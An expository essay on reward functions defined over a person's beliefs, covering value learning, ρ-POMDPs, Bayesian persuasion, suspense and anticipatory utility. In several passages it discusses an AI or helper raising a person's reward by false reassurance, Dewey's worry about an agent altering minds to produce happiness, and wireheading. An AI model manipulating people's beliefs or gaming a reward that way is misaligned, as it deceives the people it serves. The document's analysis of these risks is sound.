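# Reward functions defined over a person's beliefs rather than over world states

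## Rewards on the world and rewards on beliefs

A reward function gives each possible situation a number, with higher numbers for better situations. Computer scientists use reward functions to set a machine's goal and to describe what a person wants. Economists use the word utility for much the same thing. In most of this work, the number depends on the state of the world, such as whether a patient recovers or money arrives. Some economists and psychologists hold that a person's reward also depends on what she believes. For example, someone waiting for a biopsy result suffers from the waiting, whatever the result.

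A *world-state reward* depends only on how things are, regardless of what anyone believes about them. A *belief-dependent reward* depends, wholly or partly, on what someone believes, apart from the actions the belief leads to. The difference matters to someone trying to raise another person's reward, because they can raise a belief-dependent reward either by improving the world or by improving the person's opinion of it.

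### Reward functions and value learners

For chess, *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, assigns a reward of 1 to every position in which the player has won, −1 to every position in which the player has lost, and 0 to all others. Keeping the queen earns no reward in itself, so a player protects it only because losing it makes defeat more likely. This reward function has the form r: S → ℝ, where S is the set of states and a state describes how things stand at one moment. Many writers also include the action, as in r(s, a), so that effort can lower the reward.

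Outside games, hardly anyone can set the rewards by hand. Van Roy warns of the danger with the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and so lost his food and his daughter. The alternative is a *value learner*, a system that infers a person's reward function from behaviour or feedback and then acts to increase that reward. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, traces the problem of building one to papers by Daniel Dewey in 2011 and Nate Soares in 2014. LessWrong's *value learning* page describes Dewey's proposed agent as one that considers all possible utility functions and weights each by its probability.

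To infer rewards from choices, the learner needs an assumption about how the two are connected. Under a common one, which Van Roy sets out, a person asked which of two short sequences of events she prefers is more likely to pick the one with the higher total reward. If the totals are equal, she picks either with probability 0.5. If one total is higher by 1, she picks that sequence with probability of about 0.73, and if it is higher by 3, about 0.95. The learner then searches for the reward function that makes her actual choices most probable.

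Whether a reward is defined over the world or over beliefs depends on the arguments of the reward function r. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) studies people's beliefs in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a machine on people's judgments, but the true reward in that paper depends only on a state, an action and the next state. Another line of work models helping as an assistance game, which *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines as a game where a human and an assistant act to raise a shared reward. In a recent version, from *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the shared reward depends on the human's action, the assistant's action and a preference that only the human knows, but not on what the human believes. A learner of this design can be uncertain about many things and still not allow for the possibility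 that the person might care about her own state of mind for its own sake.

### Belief as a guide and belief as something wanted

Economists use "belief" more narrowly than most people do. *Thoughts and Players* (Molnar and Loewenstein, 2022), a survey of how economists have treated beliefs, defines them as subjective probabilities over outcomes or states of the world. A person's belief, written b, is then a set of probabilities, where b(s) is the probability she gives to state s. If only two states are possible, a single number is enough to specify b. Molnar and Loewenstein point out that beliefs in this sense, unlike tastes, have an outside standard, because one can compare a person's probability with the true chance and find it too high or too low.

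People can judge the world only through their beliefs about it. In an example from the entry on belief in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is beer in it. Her desire gives her a reason to move, and her belief determines where she goes. If the fridge is empty, having believed there was beer in it doesn't make her better off.

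Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a value learner that allows for mistakes like Sydney's. In one of their cases, a figure on a street grid takes an unnecessarily long route and ends up at a vegetarian cafe. A nearby noodle shop is closed, but she may not know it. She may have been avoiding a tempting donut store, her choices may just have been noisy, or she may have wanted noodles and thought the shop was open. The learner infers her beliefs and preferences jointly. If she was confident that the shop was open, the best explanation of her route is that she likes noodles a great deal. If she did not think it was open, her route is no evidence about whether she likes noodles.

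Stripped to a single choice, the rule in this model is that a person tends to pick the act a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ b(s) · U(s, a), summed over the states s.

The belief b weights the values of U but is not an input to U. Suppose the walker assigns probability 0.9 to the shop being open, and noodles are worth 10 to her. She chooses her route expecting a reward of 9, but she finds the door locked and gets 0, regardless of what she had believed.

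Now suppose that she enjoyed the walk because she was looking forward to the noodles. Her belief then gave her pleasure in itself, which she had even though the door turned out to be locked. To represent this, we have to move b inside the utility function, which becomes U(s, a, b). Every model of choice under uncertainty already assumes that people choose by their beliefs, which is close to a truism. Moving b adds the claim that people also want to have certain beliefs. This is a claim about their tastes, and it may hold for some people and not others, or for beliefs about health but not about noodles.

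The two claims lead to different predictions about information. Bénabou and Tirole (2016) note in *Mindful Economics* that information can never have negative value for the standard economic agent, because she can ignore any that does not improve her choice. Yet many people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain illness, refuse a test that is free, accurate and available anonymously. Their refusal is easy to explain if people have to live with their beliefs as well as use them to make choices, and hard to explain otherwise.

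Some apparent cases are weaker. Molnar and Loewenstein mention the person who buys both a lottery ticket and insurance, taking on risk with one purchase and reducing it with the other. They argue that she is buying beliefs, such as a dream of the jackpot and some peace of mind. But people also tend to overweight small probabilities, as a footnote in the same chapter reports. Someone who overestimates the chances of both a jackpot and a house fire might buy the ticket and the policy without caring how either makes her feel, so her behaviour doesn't show whether she values the beliefs themselves or only uses them to predict outcomes.

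### Where the two roles run together

A person can use her beliefs to calculate expected utility and still care about the world itself. The most common mistake is to conclude that, because she chooses by maximising this expectation, she wants the expectation to be high. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, warns against this throughout. Its author wants people he will never meet to be happy, though he will never find out whether they are. "I don't just want to think my values are satisfied," he writes. If such a person were offered a pill that would make him certain that all is well, he would judge it by his current beliefs, which imply that the pill would change nothing he cares about.

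A machine can make the same mistake. In the essay's main example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. She gives a lower rank to worlds where she notices mass graves. In other worlds the pictures don't show the killing, so she ranks those as if it had not happened. The AI infers that she minds atrocities only when she knows about them. Her reward was defined over world states, but her feedback could only reflect what she saw, and the AI mistook the limits of her knowledge for part of her preferences.

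A belief's usefulness can also be mistaken for a reward on the belief itself. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) counts both emotional comfort and job opportunities among the things that can give a belief its utility, but only the comfort makes a reward belief-dependent in the sense defined above. If confidence helps a candidate through an interview, it does so through her actions, and a world-state reward on having the job already covers it. Bénabou and Tirole similarly distinguish affective motives for holding a belief (it makes oneself or one's future look better) from functional ones (it helps one reach a goal). The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. In their example of the refused medical test, people may avoid bad news because it would distress them, because it would sap their motivation, or both.

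A complete enough description of the world's state would include people's beliefs, so any belief-dependent reward can be written as a reward on states. One might object that this makes the distinction empty, but a simple test still separates the two. Changing only what the person believes, with everything else held fixed, changes a belief-dependent reward but not a world-state reward.

The choice of notation does affect a learner, though. Van Roy observes that a person may track events in a state that exists only in her mind, and attach rewards to that state instead of the one the machine uses. The learner then has to discover both the states and their rewards. Van Roy's point is about reward learning in general, and he does not discuss hope or fear, but a state that recorded her fears would be one example of such a state.

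### Beliefs in the history of utility

Economists once took feelings about beliefs into account. When Jeremy Bentham proposed the concept of utility in 1789, he listed the pleasures and pains that make it up, and Molnar and Loewenstein note that few of them are material. His list includes the pleasures of the senses, but also those of a good reputation, memory, imagination, expectation and relief. Thirty years earlier, Adam Smith had argued that people toil because they want others to notice them with sympathy and approval.

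The change came around the middle of the twentieth century. In 1954, Leonard Savage let the probabilities in expected utility be the person's own, possibly mistaken, beliefs, but he still used them only as weights for making decisions. In 1961, George Stigler measured the value of information only by how much it improves decisions. Molnar and Loewenstein attribute this narrowing to convenience, since food and housing have prices and beliefs do not. The older view began to return in 1978, when David Kreps and Evan Porteus modelled people who care about when they learn something, apart from any use they can make of it. By 1984, Thomas Schelling was describing the mind as a consuming organ.

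This history is partisan, since Loewenstein did much of the work that revived the older view. He and Molnar call the modern treatment a century-long diversion, although by their own dates it is closer to seventy years old. But regardless of their sympathies, the idea of utility originally included beliefs, and economists removed them to get a theory they could calculate with.

### Ana's scan

Suppose Ana has had a worrying scan and knows that her chance of being well next year is 0.5. A *helper* is anyone, human or machine, who acts or speaks in order to raise another person's reward. Ana's helper can provide treatment, offer reassurance, or do nothing. Treatment raises her chance of being well to 0.7 but subtracts 0.1 from her reward for the side effects and the trouble. Ana understands what the treatment does, so her belief also rises to 0.7. Reassurance raises her belief to 0.9 without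 changing her health or subtracting anything from her reward.

| | True chance of being well (p) | Ana's believed chance (b) | Cost (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Treatment | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Reassurance | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |

Her reward is

R = (1 − w) · p + w · b − c.

The number w, between 0 and 1, is Ana's *belief weight*, the share of her reward that comes from her beliefs rather than from the world. Being well counts as 1 and being ill as 0, so the expected reward from her health is p. If w is 0, she has a world-state reward and her peace of mind matters only through its effect on what she does, while if w is 1, only her confidence counts. The formula is a simplification that assumes Ana accepts the reassurance without question and leaves out the day she finds out whether she is ill.

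Molnar and Loewenstein identify a difficulty with any w above zero. Changing reality often takes effort and other people's cooperation, while changing a belief is, at least in principle, "trivially easy". They add that something must normally keep people's beliefs from straying too far from the facts, or caring about beliefs would never have served any evolutionary purpose. A helper who is good at persuasion may loosen that constraint. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Value learning*, Dewey saw an extreme form of this danger, in which an agent rewarded for human happiness could alter the human mind until it was happy with anything.

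Two ideas from related debates are relevant to such cases. *Wireheading* means raising a measure of success directly, without achieving what it is meant to measure. The *experience machine*, imagined by the philosopher Robert Nozick, is a device that gives a person any experiences she likes while she floats in a tank.

Ana's own w is a fact about her that a learner might estimate well or badly, but the w that the learner acts on is a choice. Designers who define reward only on states and actions have already set it to zero. Should a learner set w above zero, and what follows if it does?

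## How a reward on beliefs works mathematically

Ana's formula, R = (1 − w) · p + w · b − c, is linear in her belief b, so equal increases in confidence are worth the same to her. Other people might get most of their comfort from having some hope at all, or get none until they are nearly certain. These two preferences lead to opposite choices about medical tests. Much of the mathematics for distinguishing them comes from robotics.

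### Planning from a belief

A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) models a machine that acts without seeing the full state of the world. It has states, actions and a reward r(s, a), as before. It also has a probability for each way an action might change the state, and a probability for each observation the machine might make in each state. The machine holds a belief b over the states and updates it by Bayes' rule after every observation, multiplying each state's probability by the probability of the observation in that state and then rescaling the results to sum to 1.

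Suppose a blood test comes back clear for 80% of patients who will be well next year and 20% of those who will be ill. A machine starts with a belief of 0.5 that Ana will be well, and her test comes back clear. The machine multiplies 0.5 by 0.8 and 0.5 by 0.2 to get 0.4 and 0.1, then divides 0.4 by their sum to get a new belief of 0.8. After a bad result, its belief would fall to 0.2.

Since the machine can't see the state, it plans from its belief. The reward it expects from an action is

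ρ(b, a) = Σ b(s) · r(s, a), summed over the states,

where ρ is the Greek letter rho. As in the expected-utility rule for the walker who wanted noodles, the belief only weights the rewards.

In *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (2010), Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues dropped this formula and let ρ be any function of the belief and the action. They called the result a ρ-POMDP. In one of their examples, a robot has to locate an object. If it has searched every place but one without seeing the object, it knows where the object is. A reward that depends only on the current state and action can't reflect this knowledge, because the object is in the same place whether or not the robot has worked it out. The designer could include the robot's whole history in the state, but that would hugely increase the number of states.

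A ρ-POMDP can reward the knowledge directly. A common choice is negative entropy, which for two states is

ρ(b) = 1 + b · log₂ b + (1 − b) · log₂(1 − b).

This is 0 when b is 0.5, about 0.28 when b is 0.2 or 0.8, and 1 when the machine is certain either way.

Araya-López and colleagues raise the objection to their own model that information is always a means to an end, so a properly specified problem would reward only states. They reply that designers sometimes separate gathering information from using it, as in surveillance. Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues (2020) add in *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception* that someone outside the model often makes the later decision. A surveillance robot may detect suspicious activity, for example, but its human users decide how to react.

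In robotics, a ρ-POMDP rewards the machine's own beliefs, usually so that it gathers information. A reward for Ana's peace of mind has the same mathematical form, but its purpose is for her to believe that she will be well. Negative entropy doesn't fit that purpose, because it would score her just as highly for being certain that she will be ill.

### Why a linear reward adds little for a machine

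A reward is linear in the belief b if its graph against b is a straight line. Averaging a state reward over a belief always gives a linear function, and every linear reward on beliefs is the average of some state reward. For example, if b is the probability of being well, the reward ρ(b) = b is the average of a state reward that is 1 for being well and 0 for being ill. A machine would make the same choices with either reward. Molloy (2026), in *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions*, uses linearity to distinguish ρ-POMDPs from ordinary POMDPs, since a ρ-POMDP whose reward is linear in the belief is an ordinary POMDP.

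For a machine with a correct model of its situation, then, a belief reward differs from a state reward only if it is nonlinear. A person's beliefs can be false, so even a linear belief reward can differ from a state reward. Ana's formula is linear in b, and if b always equals p, her belief weight w drops out, since (1 − w) · p + w · p = p. But reassurance raises b to 0.9 while p stays at 0.5. With w at 0.5, her reward is then 0.7, while a state reward on her health would give at most 0.5. Standard ρ-POMDPs can't represent this gap, because the machine's belief is, by construction, the correct one given what it has observed.

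### The average belief after news

Good news raises a belief and bad news lowers it. For a Bayesian who knows how the news is produced, the two effects cancel on average. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an observation o times the belief in state s after seeing it equals the probability of o in that state times the belief beforehand:

Pr(o) · b(s | o) = Pr(o | s) · b(s).

We can sum both sides of this equation over every possible observation. The right-hand side becomes b(s), because the probabilities of the observations in any given state sum to 1. The left-hand side becomes the average belief after the news, which therefore equals the belief before it. With the blood test, Ana has an even chance of moving to 0.8 or to 0.2, which average to her original belief of 0.5.

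*Suspense and Surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, 2015) illustrates this with a detective novel. If a rational reader thinks there is a 90% chance that the butler did it, the final chapter must reveal the butler's guilt 90% of the time. If an author's books always ended with a culprit other than the one the early clues suggested, readers would soon ignore those clues.

The averaging property still leaves a lot of room for influence. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor who chooses an investigation but must report its outcome in full. The judge starts with a belief of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty, and she convicts if this reaches 0.5. A fully revealing investigation would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with one that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so with probability 3/7 when he is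 innocent. It points to guilt 60% of the time, which moves the judge to exactly 0.5, and otherwise she becomes certain of his innocence. Her average belief is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, as the averaging property requires, yet she convicts twice as often, even though she knows why the prosecutor chose the investigation. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule imposes no other restriction, so any spread of beliefs with the right average can come from some kind of news.

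The property fails if the person misunderstands how news reaches her. Suppose a test would settle the question, but Ana's doctor passes on only good results. If she takes his silence to mean nothing, her belief moves to 1 half the time and stays at 0.5 otherwise, so her average belief rises to 0.75. If she had known his policy, she would have taken his silence as bad news.

### Curves and attitudes to information

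Suppose now that Ana understands the test but can't act on the result. Whether she takes it then depends only on how her reward varies with her belief. The table gives the average reward for three reward curves when her belief starts at 0.5.

| Reward from belief b | No news (b stays at 0.5) | Partly revealing news (b becomes 0.2 or 0.8) | Fully revealing news (b becomes 0 or 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
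| b | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| √b | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| b² | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

With the linear reward b, news makes no difference on average, so she would not pay to get it or to avoid it. With √b, an even chance of being well gives her a reward of 0.71. Learning that she is well would add only 0.29, while learning that she is ill would remove all 0.71, so she avoids the test. With b², an even chance gives her a reward of only 0.25. Good news would add 0.75 and bad news would remove 0.25, so she seeks out the test.

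The square root is concave, meaning its curve flattens as it rises, and the square is convex, meaning its curve steepens. News spreads out a person's possible beliefs but leaves their average unchanged, so a person with a concave reward avoids information and one with a convex reward seeks it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove the same result for someone choosing what another person will learn. Revealing nothing is best if the chooser's payoff is concave in the other person's belief, and revealing everything is best if it is convex. They note that their problem is closely connected to models in which people have preferences over their own beliefs and choose what to find out.

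Some reward curves are neither convex nor concave. Suppose a woman can sleep only if she believes she has at least a 0.5 chance of being well, and her starting belief is 0.3. She lies awake if she gets no news, and sleeps 30% of the time if a test fully reveals her health. A test designed like the prosecutor's investigation would leave her belief at 0.5 with probability 0.6 and at 0 otherwise. She would then sleep 60% of the time, so she prefers this partial information to full information or none. Kamenica and Gentzkow find the best possible expected reward for any curve by drawing a line over its gaps and dips and reading the line's height at the starting belief. Here the line runs from a reward of 0 at belief 0 to a reward of 1 at belief 0.5, and its height at 0.3 is 0.6.

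The curvature of a reward describes a person's attitude to news that she understands, but it doesn't prevent false comfort from raising the reward. All three rewards in the table increase with b, so persuading Ana without evidence that her chance is 0.9 would raise b by 0.40, √b by 0.24 and b² by 0.56. The woman who fears the test and the woman who wants it would both feel better after an unfounded reassurance.

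The averaging property also holds only from the point of view of the person who holds the belief. Suppose Ana thinks her chance of being well is 0.5, while her helper thinks it is 0.8. The helper expects a fully revealing test to raise her belief to 0.8 on average, while Ana expects no change on average. If the reward is √b, it is about 0.71 without the test. With the test, the helper predicts an average reward of 0.8 and Ana predicts 0.5. They therefore disagree about whether the test would make her feel better, even if they agree about her tastes.

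In *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, Alonso and Câmara study such differences between a politician who designs a policy experiment and a bureaucrat who learns its result. In their example, the bureaucrat's effort is a concave function of what he expects from the policy. If the two share a starting belief, no experiment can raise his effort on average. That conclusion depends on the shared belief, as Ana's disagreement with her helper shows.

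A person may also want information because she can use it. Suppose Ana must choose between a plan that gives a reward of 1 if she is well and one that gives 1 if she is ill. If she thinks both are equally likely, she can expect 0.5 without news and 1 with a fully revealing test. Her best expected reward is the larger of b and 1 − b, where b is the probability she assigns to one of the two states. This is a convex function of b, even though each plan's expected reward is linear. Satsangi and colleagues work in the other direction, showing that a planner can replace a convex belief reward made of straight pieces with a state reward for guessing the state correctly.

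A concave curve like √b has no such replacement, because having more plans to choose from can only bend the best expected reward upward. Curiosity about a medical result is therefore weak evidence that a person values the belief itself, since she might have a use for the result. Avoiding a free and accurate result is stronger but not conclusive evidence, since people may also fear that bad news would sap their motivation. A person with a concave reward might still take the test if it was useful enough. With √b, learning the truth lowers Ana's reward by 0.21 on average, so she would take the test if being able to act on the result were worth more than that.

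### Whose belief, about what, and by what path

The calculations so far use one person's belief about her own future. Other belief-dependent rewards differ in whose belief counts, what the belief is about, and whether the reward depends on how the person came to hold it.

| Feeling | Whose belief counts | What the belief is about | Does the path matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dread of a diagnosis | One's own | The future | Not in the simplest models |
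| Pride | One's own | Oneself | Not in the simplest models |
| Resentment | One's own | Another's conduct | Not in the simplest models |
| Enjoying a good reputation | Another's | Oneself | Not in the simplest models |
| Guilt at letting someone down | Another's, as far as one can guess it | What one will do | Not in the simplest models |
| Suspense at a tennis match | One's own | The future | Yes |

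What a helper could do about a belief depends on who holds it. To relieve Ana's dread, a helper has to change what Ana thinks, but improving her reputation requires changing what other people think, and she may never hear of it. How a belief might turn out to be wrong depends on what it is about. By next year it will be clear whether Ana is well then, but it may never be clear whether she is a generous person.

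Rewards on the path of a person's beliefs are the least familiar. Two spectators can start a match giving a player a 0.5 chance of winning, end it certain of the same result, and still have enjoyed it very differently. Ely and colleagues compare the semifinals of the 2011 US Open, where Federer held several match points against Djoković and lost, while Nadal dominated Murray from the start. The researchers used the score after every point to estimate each player's chance of winning and track how it changed.

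They define suspense as the expected size of the next change in belief, and surprise as the size of the change that has just happened:

suspense at time t = u( E[ Σ (b(s) at t + 1 − b(s) at t)² ] ),

surprise at time t = u( Σ (b(s) at t − b(s) at t − 1)² ).

Both sums run over the states, and E is the average over what might happen next, given what the person knows at time t. The function u turns the size of a change in beliefs into enjoyment. It rises less and less steeply, and in the baseline case it is the square root. The surprise of a match depends only on how beliefs actually moved, while its suspense also depends on how they might have moved. A missed match point can therefore be suspenseful even if beliefs hardly shift afterwards.

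Suppose a television series has two episodes in which to reveal whether the accused is guilty, and viewers initially assign guilt a probability of 0.5. If one episode reveals everything, its expected squared change in belief, summed over both states, is 0.5. Its suspense is the square root of that, about 0.71, and the other episode adds none. If the first episode instead moves viewers to about 0.85 or 0.15 and the second reveals the answer, each episode has an expected squared change of 0.25 and a suspense of 0.5, for a total suspense of 1.

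Ely and colleagues show that, because of the averaging property, every schedule that ends in certainty has the same total expected squared change in belief, Σ b(s) · (1 − b(s)), calculated from the reader's starting beliefs. They call this a "budget of variance". An author can choose how to spread it over the story but can't increase it, unless readers misunderstand what kind of book they are reading. Since u is concave, suspense is highest when the author spreads the budget evenly, which makes plot twists rarer and larger towards the end.

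*Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) tested the definition of suspense with a task based on blackjack, and the behavioural data supported it. The definition's implication that spoilers are bad is more contested. Christenfeld and Leavitt claim that readers prefer spoiled stories. Ely and colleagues reply that the effect appeared only when the experimenters announced the spoiler, so readers may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted.

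The theory also has a limit that matters for Ana: a learner that knew how her beliefs changed over time would still have to find out whether she liked those changes. The same changes that thrill a tennis fan could make a patient miserable. Ely and colleagues remark that someone awaiting the outcome of a surgery will not be in the mood for entertainment.

### What planners can now compute

A planner has to find the actions that maximise a belief-dependent reward over time. Its main tool is the value function, which gives the highest expected total reward from each starting belief. Araya-López and colleagues proved that if the reward is convex in the belief, the value function is convex too. A planner can then approximate the reward from below with linear functions and reuse much of the existing software for POMDPs.

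This covers machines rewarded for gaining information, but it leaves out concave rewards such as √b, which describes someone who avoids news. Molloy raises a similar objection for machines designed to keep uncertainty high, as in covert or privacy-preserving control. Most rewards for that purpose are concave, so methods based on convexity are of limited use.

His alternative relies on the value function being Lipschitz, which means it never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in belief. A planner can then compute the value at some beliefs and bound it at nearby ones. Earlier results for endless tasks guaranteed the Lipschitz property only for discount factors below 0.5. The discount factor is the number by which a planner multiplies rewards for each step of delay, so at 0.5 a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its full value. Molloy's proof works for every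 discount factor below 1, including those that give distant rewards much more weight. The square root needs one more step, because its slope is infinite at b = 0. Entropy has the same problem, and Molloy points out that planners can approximate it as closely as they like with linear pieces, a method that also works for √b.

The same mathematics covers path-dependent rewards. Benchetrit, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues (2025), in *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces*, write the reward as ρ(b, a, b′), where b′ is the belief after the next observation. Surprise has this form, though they use such rewards for information gathering.

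The mathematics does not determine which reward to use. In *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) add a belief reward to an ordinary state reward. They note that designers usually tune the form and weight of the belief reward by hand, and they propose a fixed weight of 1 on information gain, the expected fall in entropy measured with natural logarithms. They derive this from active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as approximate Bayesian reasoning. The derivation applies to restricted classes of problem in which making an observation does not change the thing the machine is trying to find.

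Cooper and Velasquez can check this weight because their agents also have a task to do. In three of the five environments they tabulate, agents earned the most reward with a weight of 0.5, and in the other two they did so with a weight of 1. If Ana values peace of mind for its own sake, there is no similar check on her belief weight. Her later health can show whether her belief was accurate, but not how much she valued her peace of mind.

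## Savoring and dread as utility from anticipation

*Anticipatory utility* is the pleasure (savoring) or distress (dread) that a person feels now because of what she expects later. What people give up to lengthen or shorten a wait is some evidence of how much their beliefs matter to them. In some models, a person's beliefs stay accurate and only her choices change. In others, she comes to believe whatever makes the wait more pleasant, within limits.

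### A kiss in three days

Most economic models discount the future, which implies that people prefer pleasant things early and unpleasant things late. Loewenstein (1987), in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, asked 30 undergraduates for the most they would pay now for a kiss from a movie star of their choice, and to avoid a non-lethal 110-volt shock. They answered for several delays and treated every outcome as certain. The table shows the average amounts as a share of what they would pay if the event were immediate.

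| Delay | To get the kiss | To avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 hours | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 24 hours | 1.59 | 0.99 |
| 3 days | 1.78 | 1.01 |
| 1 year | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| 10 years | 0.64 | 1.84 |

In Loewenstein's study, students would pay most for a kiss from a film star if it was three days away, and they would pay more to avoid an electric shock in ten years than an immediate one. But they discounted gains and losses of money in the usual way. Loewenstein chose a kiss because other reasons for delay hardly apply to it. A film star's kiss would be just as scarce in three days as it is now, and waiting three days instead of one allows little extra preparation.

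The survey was small, and its questions were hypothetical. The figure of 1.78 has a standard error of 0.49, so it is only about 1.6 standard errors above 1. Loewenstein also cites experiments with real shocks that gave similar results, including one in which rats tended to choose an immediate shock over a moderately delayed one.

He later asked students how much they would need, paid immediately, to spend three hours cleaning 100 hamster cages. They wanted $30 on average to do it within a week and $37 to do it a year later. Discounting predicts a lower price for the later date, but only 2 of the 37 students asked for one. Dread would explain the answers, but students might also charge extra for committing to the work without knowing how busy they will be in a year.

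Loewenstein's model adds the utility of waiting to the utility of the event. Suppose an event starts after a delay T, lasts for a time L and gives a constant utility U while it lasts. Its value today is

V(T) = ∫₀ᵀ (α/δ) · U · (1 − e^(−δL)) · e^(−δ(T − t)) · e^(−rt) dt + ∫ₜ₌ᴛ^(T+L) U · e^(−rt) dt.

The first integral adds up the savoring or dread during the wait, and the second adds up the utility of the event itself. The ordinary discount rate is r, α measures how vividly the person imagines the event, and δ measures how quickly anticipation weakens the further away the event is. Someone with a low δ already enjoys looking forward to next year's holiday. Loewenstein assumes that δ is larger than r.

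For a very brief event, the value relative to having it at once simplifies to

V(T) / V(0) = e^(−rT) + α · (e^(−rT) − e^(−δT)) / (δ − r).

Suppose that, per day, r is 0.01, δ is 0.5 and α is 0.3. A kiss worth 1 today is worth 1.43 if it comes in three days. Its value peaks at 1.49 with a delay of about six days and falls below 1 if the delay is longer than about 48 days. For a brief shock, the same numbers measure how bad the prospect is. This person would rather have the shock today than wait for it up to about 48 days, but would put it off if she could delay it longer. Loewenstein sees this pattern in people who avoid the dentist for as long as possible and then, when a reminder card arrives, ask for the first available appointment.

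The preferred timing also depends on how long the event lasts. Anticipation adds a lot to a brief pleasure, but a lasting pleasure loses more from a late start. With the numbers above, the person would want any pleasure lasting more than about 92 days to begin immediately. The model likewise predicts that people will always postpone a permanent harm, such as the loss of a leg, even if they would rather get a brief electric shock over with.

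An observer who ignored savoring and dread would misread these choices. Someone who waits three days for a kiss may look patient because she enjoys the wait, even if she discounts the future steeply. Loewenstein concludes that conventional estimates of discount rates are too low, particularly for short delays and vivid events.

Loewenstein's model assumes certainty, so it has no separate term for the person's beliefs. Bushong (2025) points out in the lecture slides *Utility from Anticipation* that today's utility can't depend on what a person will consume tomorrow, only on her beliefs about it. Once the model allows for surprises, such as finding the noodle shop locked, savoring is a belief-dependent reward, even though Loewenstein's students had no false beliefs and didn't want any.

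### Feelings that are over by the time of the event

Andrew Caplin and John Leahy brought uncertainty into the theory in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (2001). They first map each lottery, meaning a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities, to a psychological state such as calm or anxiety. Utility then depends on these states. In a simple version with two periods, a person facing the lottery ℓ gets

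u₁(φ(ℓ)) + Σ ℓ(z) · u₂(z), summed over the outcomes z.

The function φ turns the lottery into a feeling in the first period, and u₁ gives the utility of that feeling. The second term is the usual expected utility of the outcome. Since φ can take any form, two lotteries with the same average outcome can produce very different feelings. In Caplin and Leahy's application to investment, owning shares makes people anxious, so shares have to offer a higher return than they would if people cared only about the final loss.

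By the second period, the first term is fixed because the person can't change how she felt. She now cares only about u₂, so she may abandon a plan that was best when she made it. Economists call this time inconsistency. Here it arises without weakness of will, because she has already received one of the plan's benefits.

Bushong gives the example of a woman considering a $10,000 holiday. The anticipation, the trip and the memories are together worth well over $10,000 to her, but the trip and the memories alone are worth far less than that. Suppose she can cancel up to a day before departure and get back all but $50. By then she has already enjoyed the anticipation, so she would cancel. If she foresees this, she can't look forward to the trip, so she never books it. Removing the option to cancel for a refund makes her better off, because she then books the holiday, looks forward to it and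 goes.

The same inconsistency can affect saving. Bushong imagines Yugi, who lives for three periods, earns no interest and values anticipating consumption as much as consuming. His consumption utility in each period is the logarithm of what he spends. If he has $18 and can commit to a plan, he chooses to spend $3, then $6, then $9, because he can look forward to period-two spending for one period and period-three spending for two. If he can't commit, he spends $3, then $5, then $10. By period two, he can no longer look forward to spending in that period, but he can still look forward to period three, so he moves $1 to it. Yugi therefore saves more than he planned, whereas most economic work on self-control tries to explain why people save less than they planned.

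Loewenstein describes children who hoard their Hallowe'en candy until it is stale. Each day they have the same reason to wait as they had the day before. He suggests that the need for a credible date usually limits such delays, because someone who has put off opening a bottle of wine several times will find it hard to savor the prospect of drinking it on the next date she sets.

The people in Caplin and Leahy's model know the odds they face, so they can change their feelings only by changing their prospects, for instance by buying a safe bond or booking a trip. The model therefore gives beliefs value in themselves but does not allow self-deception.

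### Beliefs that balance hope against mistakes

If hope is pleasant, people might be better off with beliefs that are somewhat too rosy. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, ask which beliefs would make a person happiest over her whole life, given that she will act on them. They use the word felicity for her happiness at one moment, which includes what she expects to enjoy later. Well-being is the average of her felicity over time. In a problem with one period of waiting and one of consuming, and leaving out a constant for discounting,

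W = ½ · Ê[u] + ½ · E[u].

Ê is the expectation under her own beliefs, and E is the expectation under the true probabilities. The first half is what she looks forward to, and the second is what she gets on average. Ana's formula has the same form when her belief weight is 0.5 and her costs are zero.

Suppose a woman can stake any share of her savings, at even odds, on an event whose true probability is 0.7. Her savings start at 1, and her utility is the natural logarithm of her final savings. If she thinks the probability is b, her best stake is 2b − 1.

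| Her belief b | Share staked | Utility she expects | Utility she gets on average | Well-being W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.193 | 0.054 | 0.123 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.368 | −0.071 | 0.148 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.495 | −0.241 | 0.127 |

Her well-being is highest when she believes the probability is about 0.9. At that level of belief, she bets so much that, judging by results alone, she would do better not to bet at all.

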